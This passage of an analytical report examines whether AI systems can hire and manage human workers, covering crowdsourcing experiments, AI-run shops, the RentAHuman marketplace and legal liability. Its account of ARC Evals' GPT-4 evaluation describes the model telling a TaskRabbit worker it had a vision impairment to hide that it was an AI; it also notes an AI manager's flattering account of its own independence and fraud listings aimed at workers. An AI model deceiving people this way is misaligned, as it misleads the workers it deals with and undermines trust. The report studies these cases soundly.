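Carla could have exploited the rule by signing up again under an invented name, as her own recruit, and reporting the balloon under that name, which would have earned her $3,000. Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone succeeded at this, perhaps because the contest ended so quickly.

Word of mouth also did less than the total suggests. Participants recruited an average of only 0.8 others, so chains tended to die out. The 4,400 people came from 845 separate starting points, about five people each. A buyer who copied the scheme would still have to find the first few hundred people some other way. MIT's and DARPA's names must have helped. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) recommends that prestigious public institutions sponsor such contests to encourage people to take part.

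Many of the reports were false. The team inspected the photographs by hand and compared each claimed location with the sender's IP address, which roughly indicates a device's location, so a report of a balloon in Florida from a computer in Ohio was suspicious.

The contest shows that a small team can mobilize thousands of strangers in two days, but the task was unusually easy to divide. A correct report was useful no matter who sent it, and each balloon had to be found only once. Carla didn't have to coordinate with the people looking for the other nine balloons.

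### Flash teams

Designing and building software requires much more coordination. For *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired freelancers in 2014 through oDesk (now Upwork). They divided each project into blocks, each with a starting material, a result, a target time and one person responsible. Their software, Foundry, notified people when their turn came and passed along their files.

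One type of team turned a sketch of an app into a working prototype. A designer drew the screens, a researcher listed what users would find confusing, and the designer revised the drawings. Developers then built the app, at least three people tried it, and the developers fixed the problems. Three of these prototypes each took 18 to 31.5 hours of work and cost about $740 to $1,270. The largest project joined nine teams to make a website with three video lessons, one featuring a singer from the Frankfurt Opera, for $3,801.

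The researchers also ran an experiment in which 22 freelancers, in six teams, built the same party-planning app. Three teams followed the blocks and three made their own plans. The teams with blocks averaged 13 hours of work and about $264 in labor costs, while the self-managed teams averaged almost 24 hours and about $455. In the self-managed teams, people invented work while they waited for a colleague, and some did things in the wrong order, such as testing the rough drawings with users but never the finished app.

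The experiment was small, with only six teams. Every team with blocks used less labor than every team without them, but this would happen by chance one time in twenty. Teams that used less labor also didn't always finish sooner. The fastest team was self-managed and finished in 12 hours and 24 minutes, but it used more than 29 hours of labor. None of the six teams had a project manager, so the experiment can't show whether Foundry is better than a good project manager.

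The researchers did some managing themselves. They interviewed the applicants, chose people with high ratings, watched the chat, answered questions and replaced anyone who left. They had also worked out the blocks in advance, which is possible only when someone already knows the steps.

### Flash organizations

The Stanford group's flash teams "kept failing" on open-ended projects, according to *Flash Organizations*, by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues. Nobody could list all the steps of such projects beforehand. In 2017 the group reported on a replacement that used Foundry to hold an organization chart, which people could change as they worked.

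Three outsiders, none of them an expert in online hiring, led the test projects. A medical student wanted an app that ambulance crews could use to report injuries before they reached the hospital. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning client workshops. All three projects met their six-week deadline. Together they employed 93 freelancers for 3,261 hours and cost $89,445. Outside experts judged the quality of each product to be at least average for its kind.

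The freelancers had never met, so they relied on roles to coordinate. On a film set, a boom operator and a grip (who rigs the equipment) can work together on their first day because each knows what the other's job involves. Foundry gave everyone a role, a team and someone to report to. When a role opened, it emailed all the suitable people on a list, and the first to accept could start at once. The median hire took about 14 minutes this way, compared with 15 hours when leaders looked through the candidates and interviewed them.

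Anyone could copy the plan, edit the copy and send it for approval to the person one level up. The three projects made 566 changes this way, about two-thirds of them proposed by team leaders. The ambulance app's developers realized they couldn't continue without a server to receive the data, so the student hired three people to build one. The slowest of these hires took an hour. Nobody on Upwork knew the American rules on medical privacy, so a web security engineer in Cairo studied them for the project. Twelve poets wrote verses for the game cards, and the game makers then hired another poet to give them a common tone.

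The 14-minute figure is a little misleading because most of the recruiting had already happened. Valentine and colleagues had invited freelancers to complete a test task of one to three hours, and expert reviewers had decided who was good enough for the list. Staffing firms fill jobs quickly in much the same way. The researchers also supplied the budget, the software and help with using it. Each leader set a goal and judged whether the work was good, and the medical student took the prototype to local users in person.

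An AI system might be able to do much of this preparation. Valentine and Bernstein's *Leading the Future of Work* already recommends AI for recruiting and managing flash teams. But nearly all the evidence comes from work done on computers. The main exception is the card game, for which a worker mailed test decks to people who held game nights with their friends. Mistakes in physical work can also be harder to undo than a ruined file, which a developer can usually restore from yesterday's version. For example, a plasterer who has covered up a leaking pipe has to break open the wall.

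### Why employers don't split up more work

Most employers don't buy work in small pieces from strangers, even when it could be done on a computer. *Missing trade in tasks* (Stanton and Thomas, 2019) reports that only a small share of employers in high-wage places buy services from abroad. On the online labor market studied in the paper, employers with experience on the site were twice as likely as new ones to fill a vacancy. Differences in who applied or what they charged did not explain the gap.

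Stanton and Thomas find two reasons why experienced employers do better at hiring online. Employers get more out of it once they have tried it, and those who get little out of it leave. These departures can raise the average even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half of all new employers fill 30 percent of their vacancies and the other half fill 10 percent. The average is 20 percent, and it rises to 30 percent when the less successful half leaves. A newcomer therefore shouldn't expect practice alone to double its success.

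Lower wages would not attract many more employers, because what workers charge has little effect on whether new employers try the site. *Missing trade in tasks* concludes that online hiring grows slowly more because employers are unwilling to break up their work and send the pieces out than because the available workers are not good enough. Larger firms seem to value the site less than small ones do, perhaps because they already have staff who can do the work.

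The implications for an AI system depend on why employers are unwilling. If they are just used to doing things in-house, an AI system with no staff and no habits has an advantage, and it could gain experience quickly by posting hundreds of jobs. But employers may be right that explaining a task to a stranger and fitting the result into the rest of the work costs more than it saves, which is close to Coase's explanation of why firms exist. An AI system could write the explanations with little effort, but it would still have to find out what to put in them. The evidence that employers learn by trying suggests that at least some of their reluctance is mistaken.

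### Twenty steps in a row

Even good workers can make an unreliable project. Suppose a project has twenty steps, each of which succeeds 95 percent of the time, and any one failure ruins the project. The chance that all twenty steps succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

The buyer could double the labor cost and hire two people to work independently on each step, so that a step fails only if both fail. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance that all twenty steps succeed is then 0.9975^20, or about 95 percent.

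A patient buyer can get the same result for much less by hiring the second person only after the first has failed. This takes 21 jobs on average instead of 40, because only one step in twenty needs a second attempt. Hiring two people from the start makes sense when a delay would cost more than the extra labor.

These calculations assume that the two workers fail for unrelated reasons, that the buyer can tell when a step has failed, and that someone can redo it. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions is wrong.

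| Arrangement | Chance that all twenty steps succeed | Jobs paid for |
|---|---|---|
| One worker per step | 36% | 20 |
| Two independent workers per step | 95% | 40 |
| One worker, and a second attempt after a failure | 95% | 21 on average |
| Two workers, but 1% of the time something stops both | 79% | 40 |
| A second attempt after a failure, but the buyer notices only half the failures | 59% | 20.5 on average |
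| Two workers, except on five steps that allow only one attempt | 75% | 35 |

Shared causes of failure are common in physical work. A storm can keep both roofers at home, or an error in the drawing can lead both carpenters to cut the beam to the wrong length. In the table, each worker still fails 5 percent of the time, but one of those five percentage points comes from something that affects both workers. Adding more workers to each step would never raise the project's chance of success above 82 percent. An AI system that writes all the instructions could also be a shared cause of failure, since one misunderstanding could affect every worker it hires.

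An opponent can deliberately create a shared cause of failure. In 2011 DARPA asked teams to reconstruct shredded documents, and a member of the winning balloon team led a large group of volunteers. Rutherford and colleagues report that the group did better than any other crowd but didn't finish, partly because attackers worked together to undo the volunteers' work. In a contest the following year to find five people in five cities, opponents impersonated the winning team on social media and sabotaged the website all its searchers used, which hiring more searchers would not have protected.

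Failures that nobody notices, like insulation left out of a wall, are worse, because the buyer doesn't know to pay for a second attempt. Hiring two people doesn't help either if the buyer can't tell whose work is good. The buyer could ask three people and go with the majority when the task is to report a definite answer, such as the number on a meter, but not when it is to build a wall. If each person is right 95 percent of the time, a majority vote gives about an 86 percent chance of getting all twenty answers right, at three times the cost.

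Some steps allow only one attempt. If a digger cuts through a gas main, a second digger can't undo it. A careful buyer would spend more on those few steps, for example by paying a surveyor to mark the pipes first, and accept cheaper work on steps that are easy to redo.

### What a manager adds

The arithmetic can also be too pessimistic. The three flash organizations completed 639 tasks. If each had a 95 percent chance of going right the first time, the chance that all of them did would be less than one in a hundred trillion. The projects succeeded because people noticed problems and changed the plan before they became fatal. (Not all of the 566 changes fixed mistakes, and the projects could probably have done without some of the tasks.)

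Much of a manager's job in a firm is noticing and fixing problems, which managers can do partly because they know the site. A factory manager knows which valve shuts off the water, that the floor near the loading door won't hold a forklift, and that the official drawings were made before the back half of the building was added. A buyer who doesn't know these things can't put them in a task description. Workers with phone cameras could show an AI system much of what a manager sees, but not past events the manager knows about, such as what happened when someone last parked a forklift by the loading door.

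Managers also know their workers. Valentine and colleagues acknowledge that strangers work together less effectively than people who know each other, and they expect ordinary firms to be better suited to projects that depend on years of shared experience. The leaders of the flash organizations seem to have learned this too. They could have recruited someone new for every task but kept rehiring the same people, who needed less explanation. Trust also affects what workers tell a manager. Someone who expects to be back next week has more reason to admit that they drilled in the wrong place than someone who will never see the buyer again.

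Misunderstandings are harder to repair among strangers because it is easy to leave. Retelny and colleagues report that when the director and the illustrator of an animated film fell out over its style, the director fired the illustrator and found another. Replacing someone works if the new person can continue the existing work. In one of the self-managed teams, a developer quit and the replacement had to start from scratch, because by then the rest of the team had gone too. An electrician who takes over a half-wired house may similarly have to open up walls to find out what the last one did.

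A buyer can also hire a manager, usually by paying a general contractor, and this is probably the best way for an outsider to get a large physical project done. But a site manager, unlike a painter, has to know what the work is for to judge whether a missing drain matters. This is no problem for a buyer who wants an ordinary warehouse, but one with something to hide would have to deceive the manager for the whole project or find one willing to go along with it.

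## AI systems that have hired people

AI systems have hired people to solve image puzzles, shut car doors, sell candles and serve coffee. In each case a company or a research group supplied the money and the accounts. Sometimes the software chose the worker, the pay and the instructions, and sometimes it only sent out an offer that people had designed. These cases are fairly good evidence on whether people will work for software and how well it manages them, but poor evidence on whether an AI system could hire anyone without that backing.

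### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a research group called ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to other computers. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software, were an obstacle because the version they tested couldn't see images, so the researchers had it hire a person to solve one.

The idea of hiring someone was theirs, as the transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* makes clear. Their prompt told the model to get a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. The test then went like this:

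1. The model described the task, offered $20 and picked a worker from TaskRabbit's list.
2. The worker asked whose email address to use, and had opened the 2Captcha account within 16 minutes of the first message.
3. The model tried to log in to the new account and met another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass this to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher deleted the plan and wrote in a better one, that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.
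4. The model sent the worker a screenshot, entered the answer and met yet another puzzle. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide this, and replied that it had a vision impairment.
5. The worker solved the second puzzle. Before entering the answer, the model wrote a five-star review and added a 10 percent tip, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researcher didn't want to press the worker any further and ended the test.

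A researcher also did all the typing and clicking, because ARC Evals hadn't built a browsing tool yet. The model wrote commands such as "click on Log in," and the researcher carried them out and described each new page in text. ARC Evals said the researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear. ARC, the group's parent organization at the time, said an employee supervised the model whenever it dealt with people who didn't know about the test.

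The lie about the vision impairment, which the model came up with by itself, made the test famous. The test is less impressive as an example of hiring. The model found a worker quickly and the bill was $28.64, so neither workers nor money was scarce, but it lacked the competence to use the worker well. It didn't think of asking for more help, and it stopped to write a review while a puzzle was about to expire. It also never had to pass TaskRabbit's checks on new customers, because the researchers had given it a working account. The only check it faced was the worker's question, which it got past with a one-line answer.

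GPT-4 is now several generations old. Current models can read images and operate a browser, so a researcher who repeated the test would need to do much less. In its later tests, ARC Evals stopped helping models that got stuck and stepped in only when a model refused a task.

### Closing a car door

Waymo's driverless taxis can't leave if a passenger leaves a door open. In a pilot program in Atlanta, the delivery company DoorDash notifies couriers near the car and pays one of them to shut the door. One offer in early 2026 was $11.25, with $6.25 for a trip of less than a mile and $5 more once the door was verifiably closed. In Los Angeles, the same kind of job paid up to $24 through Honk, a roadside assistance app.

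This works well without requiring much intelligence. Every job is the same, so nobody has to write new instructions, and the couriers already know how to close a door. They are already nearby because they deliver food. The car can detect whether the door is shut, so Waymo doesn't need to trust a photograph or send an inspector. If the first courier never arrives, Waymo can ask another a few minutes later. The shared failures and hidden mistakes that can ruin a twenty-step project rarely arise in a one-step job.

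Paying $11.25 for the job can cost less than sending an employee. An employee on $30 an hour who spent 40 minutes driving there and back would cost $20, and the taxi would earn nothing and might block a lane while it waited. The pay still looks high for the effort. If the job takes ten minutes including the trip, $11.25 works out at $67.50 an hour.

An open car door triggers an offer without a language model having to decide anything, much as a low tank of heating oil can trigger a delivery. People at the two companies agreed on the arrangement beforehand, and their agreement also covered the checks on the buyer. Few tasks are so standard that a company can define them once and buy them thousands of times. Waymo plans to eliminate the need for this one by fitting later vehicles with automatic doors.

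### How RentAHuman works

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents can book people, and it aims to cover almost any task. A person can post a job on its website, as on other gig platforms, and software can post one through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An agent connected either way can search for workers by skill, location and rate, or post a listing with a price and the number of workers needed. The platform holds the payment until the agent confirms that the work is done.

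Within two weeks of its launch, the platform reported that 539,000 workers had signed up. But after the first few days, buyers posted only about 10 to 15 new listings a day.

Those listing figures come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which is based on a February 20 download of all 303 publicly visible listings. Of these, 99 had come through software channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10. Buyers had marked 37 listings as completed.

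The listings drew 50,953 applications, according to the paper's text, but its breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. The lower figure may be right, because the paper's other percentages match it. Even at that figure, there were about two and a half applications for every place.

The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since a single listing can ask for hundreds of people. Buyers filled 295 of those places, or 2.4 percent. The paper reports that 97.4 percent of listings were at least partly filled, which can't be right, because 168 of the 303 were still open. The error seems to come from dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 listings.

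But the 2.4 percent figure understates how well the platform worked. A few listings asked for as many as 500 people to follow a social media account, and these dominate the count of places. Counting listings instead gives a better idea of a typical buyer's chances.

| Way of counting | Filled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Places with a worker | 295 of 12,049 | 2.4% |
| Listings marked assigned, partly filled or completed | 85 of 303 | 28% |
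| The same, without completed listings that show no worker | 50 of 303 | 17% |

These shares are close to the one in five jobs that led to a hire on the remote-work platform Stanton and Thomas studied. The median of 29 applicants per listing is similar too. Some of the open listings were also only days old and may have led to a hire later.

The last row matters because 35 of the 37 completed listings had no recorded worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many buyers get the work done for free. One of them applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the buyer never accepted the application or paid. This could be common, since a buyer who asks for proof with the application has little reason to pay afterward. But this was a single test, and some buyers may have closed their listings without updating the count.

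Only 14 of the 303 listings required someone to be physically present at a particular place. One job was to deliver a cold drink to the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Most of the jobs could be done from anywhere, including software development, phone calls and a $90 commission to design a body for a robot, which drew 31 applications.

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abusive listings. They classed 12 as reconnaissance and verification, 8 as account fraud, 5 as social media manipulation, 5 as referral fraud, 4 as impersonation and 1 as getting around login codes. These add up to 35, but elsewhere in the paper they count 51 and don't explain the difference. The abusive share is therefore 12 to 17 percent. Earlier researchers they cite put the share at about 30 percent on Freelancer.com, which long predates AI agents.

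### Who posted the listings

RentAHuman labels each listing with the type of buyer, but the labels are almost useless for telling people from software. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human," including all 99 that came through software channels. One MCP account posted 20 listings, all labeled "human," typically 28 seconds apart and under display names that included "Claude" and "User." Another buyer wanted workers to phone a public library, ask about its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. Related listings used an address that only a program on the buyer's own computer could reach, so probably no person was waiting for the answers.

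The channel is better evidence than the label of whether an AI is involved, but it isn't conclusive. A person can write a short script that posts twenty jobs through the API without using any AI. An AI agent can also post jobs through a browser, which makes its listings look like a person's.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported more recent figures in October, from a study by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Of the 779 listings YeckehZaare analyzed, 676 (87 percent) were labeled "human," 72 were labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other." YeckehZaare warned that the user or the platform sets these labels and that nobody can verify them from the public data. If the platform still labels listings as it did in February, many of the 676 may have come from software.

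People can also mistake a person's offer for an AI's, because being hired by an AI is part of the attraction. In October the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler, not an AI, used RentAHuman to pay someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

Alexander Liteplo, the platform's founder, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents." This suggests that some listings fall into a middle category, where a person decides what they want and an agent writes the listing and deals with the applicants. Neither study can measure this category. An AI system probably decided on its own that it needed a person in only a small minority of listings.

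Pérez Colomé reports that only half of the jobs need a body, but that is still a far higher share than Mehta and Deshkumar's 14 in 303. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since a job that someone can do in any city still needs a body. One of the physical jobs, in Porto, paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason. A worker who will do that for €9 would presumably also deliver a box without asking what's in it, but neither job shows how people respond to a request that looks dangerous.

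RentAHuman has plenty of workers, and $25 is not much money, but the platform is short of tasks worth paying for. Liteplo says the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on things anyone can do. Another explanation is that most AI agents don't yet run anything that requires errands. A building manager needs a plumber, a cleaner and a locksmith every month, while an agent that answers emails rarely needs anyone to go anywhere.

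### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna the job of opening a store there and making a profit. Luna had a corporate card, internet access and a budget of $100,000. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026), and the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, didn't expect it to make much money.

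Luna found painters online and commissioned a muralist, which is very similar to the bedroom job. It also designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the stock of candles, prints, games and books (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone, according to the launch announcement quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Some applicants didn't know at first that an AI was interviewing them. Luna hired two full-time workers, Fortune (2026) reports, and had hired three people by the summer. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

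Andon Market opened in April. According to Claw Times, which summarizes a Business Insider report, the staff schedule failed the day after the grand opening, and Luna emailed its employees to ask whether anyone could come in. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large orders the shop didn't need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this was unlikely.

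The AI-managed shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), which relays a report in *Time*. At that rate, about $7,800 a month, the rest would last another eight months, far short of the three-year lease. The fall overstates the loss somewhat, because part of the money went on stock and fittings that the shop still had. There was also no human-managed shop to compare it with. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and a person with the same lease and budget might have lost some too.

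Luna gave a more flattering account in Andon Market's online post *On Running a Real Business*. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. The number of decisions may be accurate, but an AI system's description of its own independence is weak evidence, especially when the system has memory problems.

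### Seventeen late arrivals

Those memory problems became obvious when Luna managed an employee who was often late. Six days before hiring this person, Luna had written an employee handbook that said three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would come around the fourth shift.

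Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 and let the others pass, according to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Other problems included charging personal snacks to the company card and leaving the shop floor without permission. Stan reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no action under the contract. Other employees said Luna had told them not to worry too much about being late.

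In July people at Andon Labs stepped in:

1. They asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit.
2. Luna found the handbook, noticed the pattern and proposed a formal warning.
3. The staff told Luna that they had already spoken to the employee in person several times, without success.
4. Luna decided on dismissal and recommended that a person break the news in a conversation.
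5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Andon Labs said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. In its announcement, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company also described the firing as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act." The reminder seems to conflict with the company's rule, reported in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers, then decided to fire one*, that people intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, since letting someone come in late is neither. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

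An employee who worked under Luna, the shop's AI boss, told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity." The employee was more worried about the shop's failure to make money than about the dismissal. After a camera image showed someone using a phone during a slow hour, Luna tightened the phone rules in the handbook but didn't track whether anyone followed them. Luna's management fell far short of the constant, expert coaching that Davidson and Hadshar assume in their tenfold estimate.

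Luna had enough applicants, and money was not yet short when these problems began. The shop lacked a competent manager. It is slightly uncertain which model failed in that role, because Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models during the experiment.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, with an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona chose the coffee beans, set the menu prices, managed the accounts and applied for food permits, and that most customers didn't know the manager wasn't human. To find a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the résumés, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

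Again, hiring went better than running the business. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café took in a little over $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left. Some of the money had gone on strange purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept going bad, Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones, for sandwiches that needed fresh tomatoes. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame."

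The incident with the eggs shows an advantage of hiring people that a robot might not offer. The baristas had the common sense to correct the manager before it blew up an oven. An AI system that gives poor instructions can therefore still get decent results if the workers understand the job and care enough to object. That works in a café, where the work is familiar to everyone. It would help less with the library calls on RentAHuman, where the workers saw only one small task and couldn't know whether the overall plan made sense.

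Money was tighter in Stockholm than in San Francisco, mostly because of how Mona spent it. A larger budget would have lasted longer, though Mona might have used some of it to buy more tomatoes.

### What people did for the software

Hardly any of these buyers needed many workers, so the cases don't show what would happen if an AI system tried to hire 500 electricians. Even the RentAHuman listings with 500 places required little more than a click. People also did much of the work that would have been hardest for the software.

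| Case | Model | What people arranged | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit test, 2023 | GPT-4 | The idea, the account, the card, the browsing and a key step in the reasoning | Competent management |
| Waymo doors | No language model needed | The contract, the price and the rule for sending an offer | Tasks standard enough to automate |
| RentAHuman | Various, mostly unknown | Probably the choice of most tasks | Useful tasks |
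| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6, possibly Opus 4.8 later | The lease, the card, legal employment, the reminder and the dismissal itself | Competent management |
| Stockholm café | Gemini | The company, the budget and corrections from the staff | Competent management, then money |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer stronger models than any in the table. These would probably not order eggs for a café without a stove, and they would be less likely to let a puzzle expire while writing a review. Luna may not even need a better model to remember the handbook, since an ordinary program could count late arrivals and send an alert after the third. Better management could also ease the shortage of tasks, because an agent that can run a building or a shop will have errands to give out.

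A better model would still not have known about the conversations that Andon Labs' staff had with the late employee until somebody mentioned them. Nor would it automatically have had a lease. Luna could look for a painter within minutes, but it started with premises, a bank card and a registered company, which a landlord and a bank had presumably checked. The same goes for Mona's food permits. An agent can fill in the forms, but the authorities expect a business that they can inspect. (Who is liable for tasks that software orders is a separate question.)

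Andon Labs promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." An AI system with money but no company behind it couldn't make that promise. It might still find someone to walk in circles for €9, since the worker risks only ten minutes. Someone considering leaving a steady job to work for it would have more reason to ask who guarantees the wages, so it might have to pay much more, or in advance, to persuade them.

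## Who answers for hired work

The people who worked in Andon Labs' shop could have sued the company if their wages didn't arrive, because it was their legal employer. The software that managed them couldn't have been their employer, because American wage law defines an employer as a person, which includes companies and other organizations but not programs. When an AI agent hires somebody, a court or tax office therefore has to find the human or company behind it. How soon anyone looks for them depends mostly on the size of the job.

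### From an errand to a building site

Suppose a buyer in an American city wants a small workshop in the backyard, with lights and sockets. At seven points between the order and the last payment, somebody has to give a name that others can check. The rules vary by state and city, but they usually work like this:

1. The contract needs two parties that a court can hold to it, so the buyer has to be a person or a company.
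2. The building permit names the owner of the land and usually the builder. Many cities exempt small sheds, but not their wiring.
3. The electrician needs a license, and in many states so does the builder. In California, an unlicensed person can take only jobs under $1,000 that need no permit and no employees.
4. The builder needs insurance. Almost every state requires employers to cover injuries to their workers, and careful customers also ask for cover against damage to the property.
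5. The builder has to check that each employee may work in the United States and sign a form to confirm it. Independent contractors don't need this form, but it is illegal to use one while knowing that they lack permission to work.
6. The buyer pays from an account at a bank or card company, which has to know who its customers are.
7. The builder withholds tax from the crew's wages. If the buyer is a business, it generally has to report what it pays an unincorporated contractor once the total reaches $2,000 in a year.

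The builder handles the license, the insurance, the work permission and most of the tax. That leaves the buyer with the contract, the payment and the permit, and many builders will apply for the permit too.

| Requirement | Delivering a parcel | Painting a bedroom | Building a workshop with power | Building a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The platform's standard terms | A message or a short quote | A written contract | Contracts with designers, builders and often a lender |
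| Payment account | A card on the platform account | A card or bank transfer | Transfers in stages | A company account and proof of funds |
| Tax | Mostly the courier's own | Mostly the painter's own | The builder's, for the crew | The same for every firm on site |
| Work permission | The platform's check, if any | Only for the painter's employees | For the builder's crew | For every firm's employees |
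| Insurance | The courier's or the platform's | The painter's, if any | For injuries and damage | The same, plus cover for the unfinished building |
| License | To drive, if the courier does | In some states | For the electrician, often also the builder | For engineers and several trades |
| Permit | None | Usually none | For the wiring, often also the building | For land use, construction and fire safety, with inspections |

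For an errand, a single account satisfies nearly all of these checks, so an AI agent that uses its owner's account passes them without having an identity of its own. Whether anyone could enforce the contract also matters less for an errand. A courier has little reason to care whether a court could find the buyer if the platform already holds the courier's $25. A builder who has to buy $20,000 of timber before the next payment cares a lot, and may ask for a deposit. For a warehouse project, the lender, the insurer and the city's inspectors will also have questions, which supports Lee's point that local officials would want to meet the chief executive.

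The payment account is probably the hardest of these checks to avoid on small jobs. The Iranian lawyer who wrote JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* found ordinary cards and bank transfers on RentAHuman's payment page, although *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the site as reliant on cryptocurrencies. When the lawyer signed up from Iran to work, he or she was told that paid tasks were not available there. That check applied to a worker rather than a buyer, but the same banks and card companies usually serve both.

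### When the work does harm

Suppose a painter carelessly lets a ladder fall on a neighbor's car, and the repair costs $4,000. The neighbor can sue the painter. Whether anyone else has to pay depends on who the painter was working for.

If a decorating firm employs the painter, the firm is liable too, even if it chose and trained the painter well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It covers harm done in the course of the job, so the firm wouldn't normally have to pay if the accident had happened while the painter was using the ladder to clean the gutters at home. The usual justification is that the firm profits from the work and can insure against accidents.

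If a householder hired the painter as an independent contractor, the householder usually owes the neighbor nothing. A buyer can be liable, though, if they chose the contractor carelessly, controlled how the contractor did the work, or hired them for certain especially dangerous jobs, such as blasting. Otherwise the neighbor depends on the painter having $4,000 or insurance.

Courts consider how the work is done as well as what the contract says when deciding whether somebody is an employee, and they don't always agree. According to JURIST, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their work. An appeals court in Amsterdam ruled the other way on similar drivers in January 2026.

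According to JURIST, the case for employment gets stronger the more exactly an algorithm specifies what a worker must do. If so, a worker who gets instructions through an earpiece all day looks much more like an employee, though they may also be more productive, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. The company that runs the system could then owe the minimum wage and have to pay for the fallen ladder. It could reduce that risk by leaving more decisions to the worker, but would lose some of the extra output.

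Criminal courts usually punish the person who commits the act, but not if someone else used that person without their knowledge. In an English case from the 1570s, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and his wife was an innocent agent, the term for a person used to carry out a crime without knowing it.

An innocent agent can know some of the facts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites a 1950 English ruling that a helper must at least know the "essential matters" that make up the offense to be guilty of it. A courier who believes a box contains books is therefore not liable, but one who suspects something worse and avoids asking may be, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

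### An order placed by an AI agent

Suppose Dana asks an AI agent to have a dead tree removed. The agent hires someone who has a chainsaw but no insurance, and the tree falls on the neighbor's garage.

Dana owes the agreed fee. Nearly every American state has a statute that lets programs form contracts for their users, even if nobody reviewed the terms. The tree cutter, if careless, is liable for the garage but may be unable to pay. The neighbor could also sue Dana for choosing the cutter carelessly. The agent never asked about insurance, and a court would probably treat that omission as Dana's own. If Dana had left the choice to a property manager, the manager might have had to pay part of the damages. Software can't be made to pay, so using an AI agent could leave a buyer with more liability than using a person.

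The view that existing law is good enough rests mainly on the idea that an AI agent is a tool, and whoever uses it answers for the result. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A new EU product liability law, due to apply from December 9, 2026, will let people injured by defective software claim from its maker without proving carelessness.

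JURIST is less confident, pointing out that a worker hired through RentAHuman might have a contract with the agent's developer, the account holder or RentAHuman itself. For an ordinary job, the account holder seems the obvious party to the contract, since their money pays for the work. The answer is less clear when an agent does something its user never asked for. If Dana set a limit of $500 and the agent agreed to pay $5,000, a court would have to decide whether the tree cutter or Dana should bear the loss from the agent's mistake.

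### Crimes that nobody ordered

To convict someone of a serious crime, a court usually needs proof that they meant to do wrong or knew the risk. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook argues that this leaves a "responsibility gap" when an AI agent plans a crime and hires people to carry it out. Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios, mostly analyzed under English law:

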